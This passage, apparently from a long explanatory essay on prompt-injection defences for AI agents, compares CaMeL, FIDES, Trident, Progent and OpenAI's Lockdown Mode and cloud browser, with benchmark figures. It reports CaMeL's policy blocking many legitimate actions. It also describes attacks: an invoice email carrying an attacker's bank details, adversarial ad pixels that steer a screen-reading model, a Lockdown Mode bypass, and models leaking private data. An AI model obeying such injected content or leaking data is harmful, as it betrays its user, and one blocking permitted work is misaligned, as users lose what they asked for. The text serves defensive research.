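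Models don't yet make this judgement reliably. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with the rightful recipients when those recipients needed it, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

In an early benchmark cited in *Loyal Agents* (2026), GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time. The paper summarises several attempts to reduce such disclosures. AirGapAgent gives the agent only the data relevant to its task, so a hostile app that misrepresents the situation can't obtain the rest. Training on a small set of invented examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures without hurting task performance. Another design, with separate filters for incoming and outgoing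 messages, reduced both successful attacks and leaks. According to *Loyal Agents*, these methods don't address a recipient whose interests oppose the user's, such as a seller who keeps probing for the most the user would pay.

GAAP asks the user, which is more dependable because ordinary code enforces the answer. But each permission specifies an item and a recipient, not a purpose. If the user let a company have their postal address for a delivery, GAAP would also let the assistant include the address in a product question to the same company.

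### The assistant works a screen

When a user asks an assistant to change a setting on a website, there may be no specific tool for doing so, so the assistant looks at the screen and clicks. Foerster and colleagues explain that ordinary permission rules fail here because a click at the same coordinates could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

One method for fixing the plan in advance has the planner model write every step as a sequence of observing, verifying and acting. At each step, a reader model first describes the screen. The agent then checks a prediction, such as whether a login page is open, and uses the result to choose among branches already in the plan. The planner model never sees the screen. A CaMeL-style agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts using this method, compared with 11 without it.

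The headline result is that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this counts a task as solved if any one of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the protected version solved only 28% of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without protection. Applying the best-of-five figure to a live account assumes that something can recognise the right plan before it runs. Otherwise, a failed attempt might already have submitted a form or deleted a file.

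An agent can also choose its steps one at a time, as FIDES does, while the screen's contents stay hidden from the planner model. This version solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for the fixed plan. Neither version prevents branch steering. Foerster and colleagues got past their strictest check by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the reader model returned plausible but wrong coordinates.

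### Users add connectors at will

A user who says "connect my recipe app and order what's missing" adds a component the designer has never examined. The app may need the list of ingredients, but the assistant's context could also contain the user's medical appointments. *The Claws in Plain Sight* stresses that an assistant's permission to read its context doesn't include permission to pass it to an outside tool.

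Software also needs a description of who receives what data when the assistant uses a connector. Saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to the mail provider and the recipient. Stanley and colleagues propose a public library of these descriptions that volunteers would write and anyone could audit, but it wouldn't include brand-new connectors.

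Sometimes the user doesn't choose the assistant's tools. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes functions that each website can choose to offer ChatGPT, such as updating a shopping cart. ChatGPT uses them in the user's signed-in session. OpenAI warns that these tools may do things the visible page can't, and that they bring new risks of data theft and prompt injection. A designer's list of components could therefore be out of date as soon as the user opens another page.

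### Having a model write the rules

In a household with no security officer, a model can write a policy for each request. But an attacker may influence that model, as the adaptive attack on Progent's rule updates tried to do.

Trident gives the job of writing rules to a separate model that never receives outside content. It handles the caterer's email as follows.

1. The rule-writing model receives the user's request, the company's permanent policy and the tool descriptions. It allows one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor in the company's records, and messages to Jane and one vendor contact. It leaves the vendor's account number and address blank.
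2. The planner model sends the reader model a form asking whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors on file sent it. The planner model sees these answers. The amount and a drafted reply stay hidden from it.
3. The planner model looks up the vendor. Ordinary code copies the account number and address from the vendor's record into the rules.
4. The payment goes ahead only if it uses that account. The attacker's bank details fail the check, and so does the message with the attendee list, because its address isn't on file.
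5. If the caterer also charges a small damage fee, the second payment exceeds the limit of one, and the software asks the user.

Trident counts how much the email can tell the planner model. A yes-or-no answer uses 1 bit of an "influence budget" *β*, and a choice among three vendors uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A second budget, *σ*, covers signals such as whether an action succeeded. With everything else held constant, an attacker can choose among at most

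2^(*β* + *σ*)

different sequences of visible actions. Trident's developers proved this in Lean. If both budgets are zero, hostile text can't change the sequence at all.

In practice the bound is loose. The median run in the tests used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow about 16.8 million sequences, although the permanent policy still limits what each sequence can contain. The tests ran without a binding budget, so the good results came from hiding text, checking rules and asking the user.

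The developers also built a benchmark, ReplanInject, for the kind of task that AgentDojo mostly lacks. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the assistant has to read untrusted content to know what to do, and the attack is inside that content. The table gives results for GPT-4.1, then Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack success rates assume that the user approves every request.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
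|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% / 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| FIDES, no approvals | 5.1% / 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| FIDES, with approvals | 36.6% / 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% / 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% |

With the same two models, Progent completed 35.4% and 55.7% of tasks under attack. When the user approved every policy update, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on which of the four models was tested.

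No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Anthropic's planted-command study suggests that real users won't reject them all, so the figures in the table are probably closer to what would happen in practice. Under attack, Trident prompts the user only about once per task. FIDES completed more tasks with Sonnet 4.5, but it prompted the user more often, and its planner model read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs.

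Trident does worst on the requests that make general assistants attractive. On the 18 tasks where the content decides which actions to take, it completed 22.0% to 41.4% of runs under attack. On the three "do what this email says" tasks, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. A run cost $0.10 to $0.24 and took 34 seconds on average with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5.

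The caterer example also depends on a company having trusted vendor records. A household that receives its first invoice from a plumber has no such record, so the user would have to check the account number. However, a single benchmark run suggests that a general assistant could start with simple default rules for its permanent policy. When the developers replaced their hand-written policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and restricted all writing, Trident with GPT-4.1 completed 52.5% of tasks under attack instead of 54.2%, and the attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 5.8%.

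### Three views of what is achievable

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that "general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences depend on current language models. They ask instead which useful agents people can build safely today, and propose narrower ones based on their design patterns. They work through ten examples, including a booking assistant and a chatbot that answers questions about medication leaflets. Such an agent has a fixed purpose and a developer who writes its rules, much like the older government systems.

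CaMeL and FIDES without approvals each stopped nearly every attack on ReplanInject but completed less than 10% of the tasks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows a similar trade-off with a computer-checked proof. An agent can prevent certain injected leaks if it permanently gives up every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as it reads something untrusted. The proof doesn't cover tools whose replies depend on the request, which would exclude an ordinary web search. Trident's theorem is a partial counterexample because it proves a limit on what the software permits a fairly general agent to do, but a permitted payment may still be one the user didn't want.

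Foerster and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting fixed plans to become more useful as models reason better, with no change to the security design. They compared nine planner models on 17 screen tasks. GPT-5 solved 12 and Grok-4 came next with 10, while changing the model that read the screen made little difference. The multi-agent tests of CaMeL showed a similar pattern, with the strongest models generally losing less utility than weaker ones.

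A better planner can anticipate more situations, but it can't predict what an unopened email says. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 7.4% of ReplanInject tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In 574 of GPT-4.1's 1,215 runs, CaMeL's policy blocked an action unrelated to the attacker because the action depended on untrusted data. Better planning alone wouldn't remove those refusals. *Kaer* (2026) argues that a plan covering every possible outcome becomes either too complex to analyse or so permissive that it exposes the system to injection. It proposes letting the system repair its plan within limits during the task, while keeping untrusted feedback isolated.

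OpenAI relies mainly on training models to resist attacks, and on containing the damage when training fails. It compares an assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software caps the refunds. Training makes ChatGPT refuse most of the attacks that OpenAI knows about. For the rest, a safeguard called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or asks the user. OpenAI says its link protection is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a web address, and doesn't guarantee that the linked page's content is trustworthy.

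Training a model to resist injections keeps the flexibility that strict plans lose. *SecPO* (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B this way, which substantially reduced the success of strong attacks that weren't in its training. The model completed 43 of 60 tasks on AgentDyn, as many as before the training. In one task it found that the user's new shoes had a poor rating, then chose and bought a better pair within the budget.

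A model's resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. In *Trident*'s tests, Sonnet 4.5 with no other defence resisted every AgentDojo attack but obeyed 12.9% of those on ReplanInject, where the attacker's request resembles the work the user asked for. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and *Trident* avoided newer models because companies train them against this type of attack, so current products may do considerably better.

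Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are still more convincing about requests that take all their actions from untrusted text, since Trident also has to fall back on the user there. Foerster and colleagues' optimism is more justified for routine jobs whose steps a planner can predict. Trained resistance helps with both kinds, but it shouldn't be the only protection for payments or private files.

### How OpenAI's products limit the assistant

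OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests, for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Users lose live web browsing, images from the web, the Deep Research and Agent modes, and file downloads for analysis, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory or file uploads, and it doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents data leaks, and TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to fix a flaw that let researchers bypass it. In company accounts, administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app change or send anything unless they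 are confident an attacker couldn't see the result.

For tasks that need a live website, ChatGPT can use a browser on a separate computer in the cloud. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser has its own cookies and doesn't have the user's saved passwords or existing logins. By default, ChatGPT asks before visiting a new site. Users can let it approve addresses that look safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Payments and bookings need a separate confirmation. When a site requires a password, the user types it into a secure form that the model can't read.

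The user has to sign in again on each site, and some sites block automated browsers. Only the browser is separate, not the account, so after the user signs in to a bank, ChatGPT acts as that user, and the login remains available to later tasks until it expires. A separate account with fewer rights would limit the damage more, but the website would have to offer one.

ChatGPT can also work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes settings for choosing which websites and desktop apps ChatGPT may use. Working in the user's Chrome is more convenient than using the cloud browser but gives up much of the cloud browser's isolation. OpenAI labels some features of this kind "Elevated Risk". In Codex, the label applies to the option that removes confirmation for each website and to browser history,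 which Codex must ask to use every time.

None of these settings lets a user safely leave ChatGPT to handle the caterer's email unsupervised. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT could summarise an uploaded copy of the email but couldn't open the caterer's website to pay the invoice. It might be able to pay using the cloud browser, but the user would have to notice that the bank details had changed.
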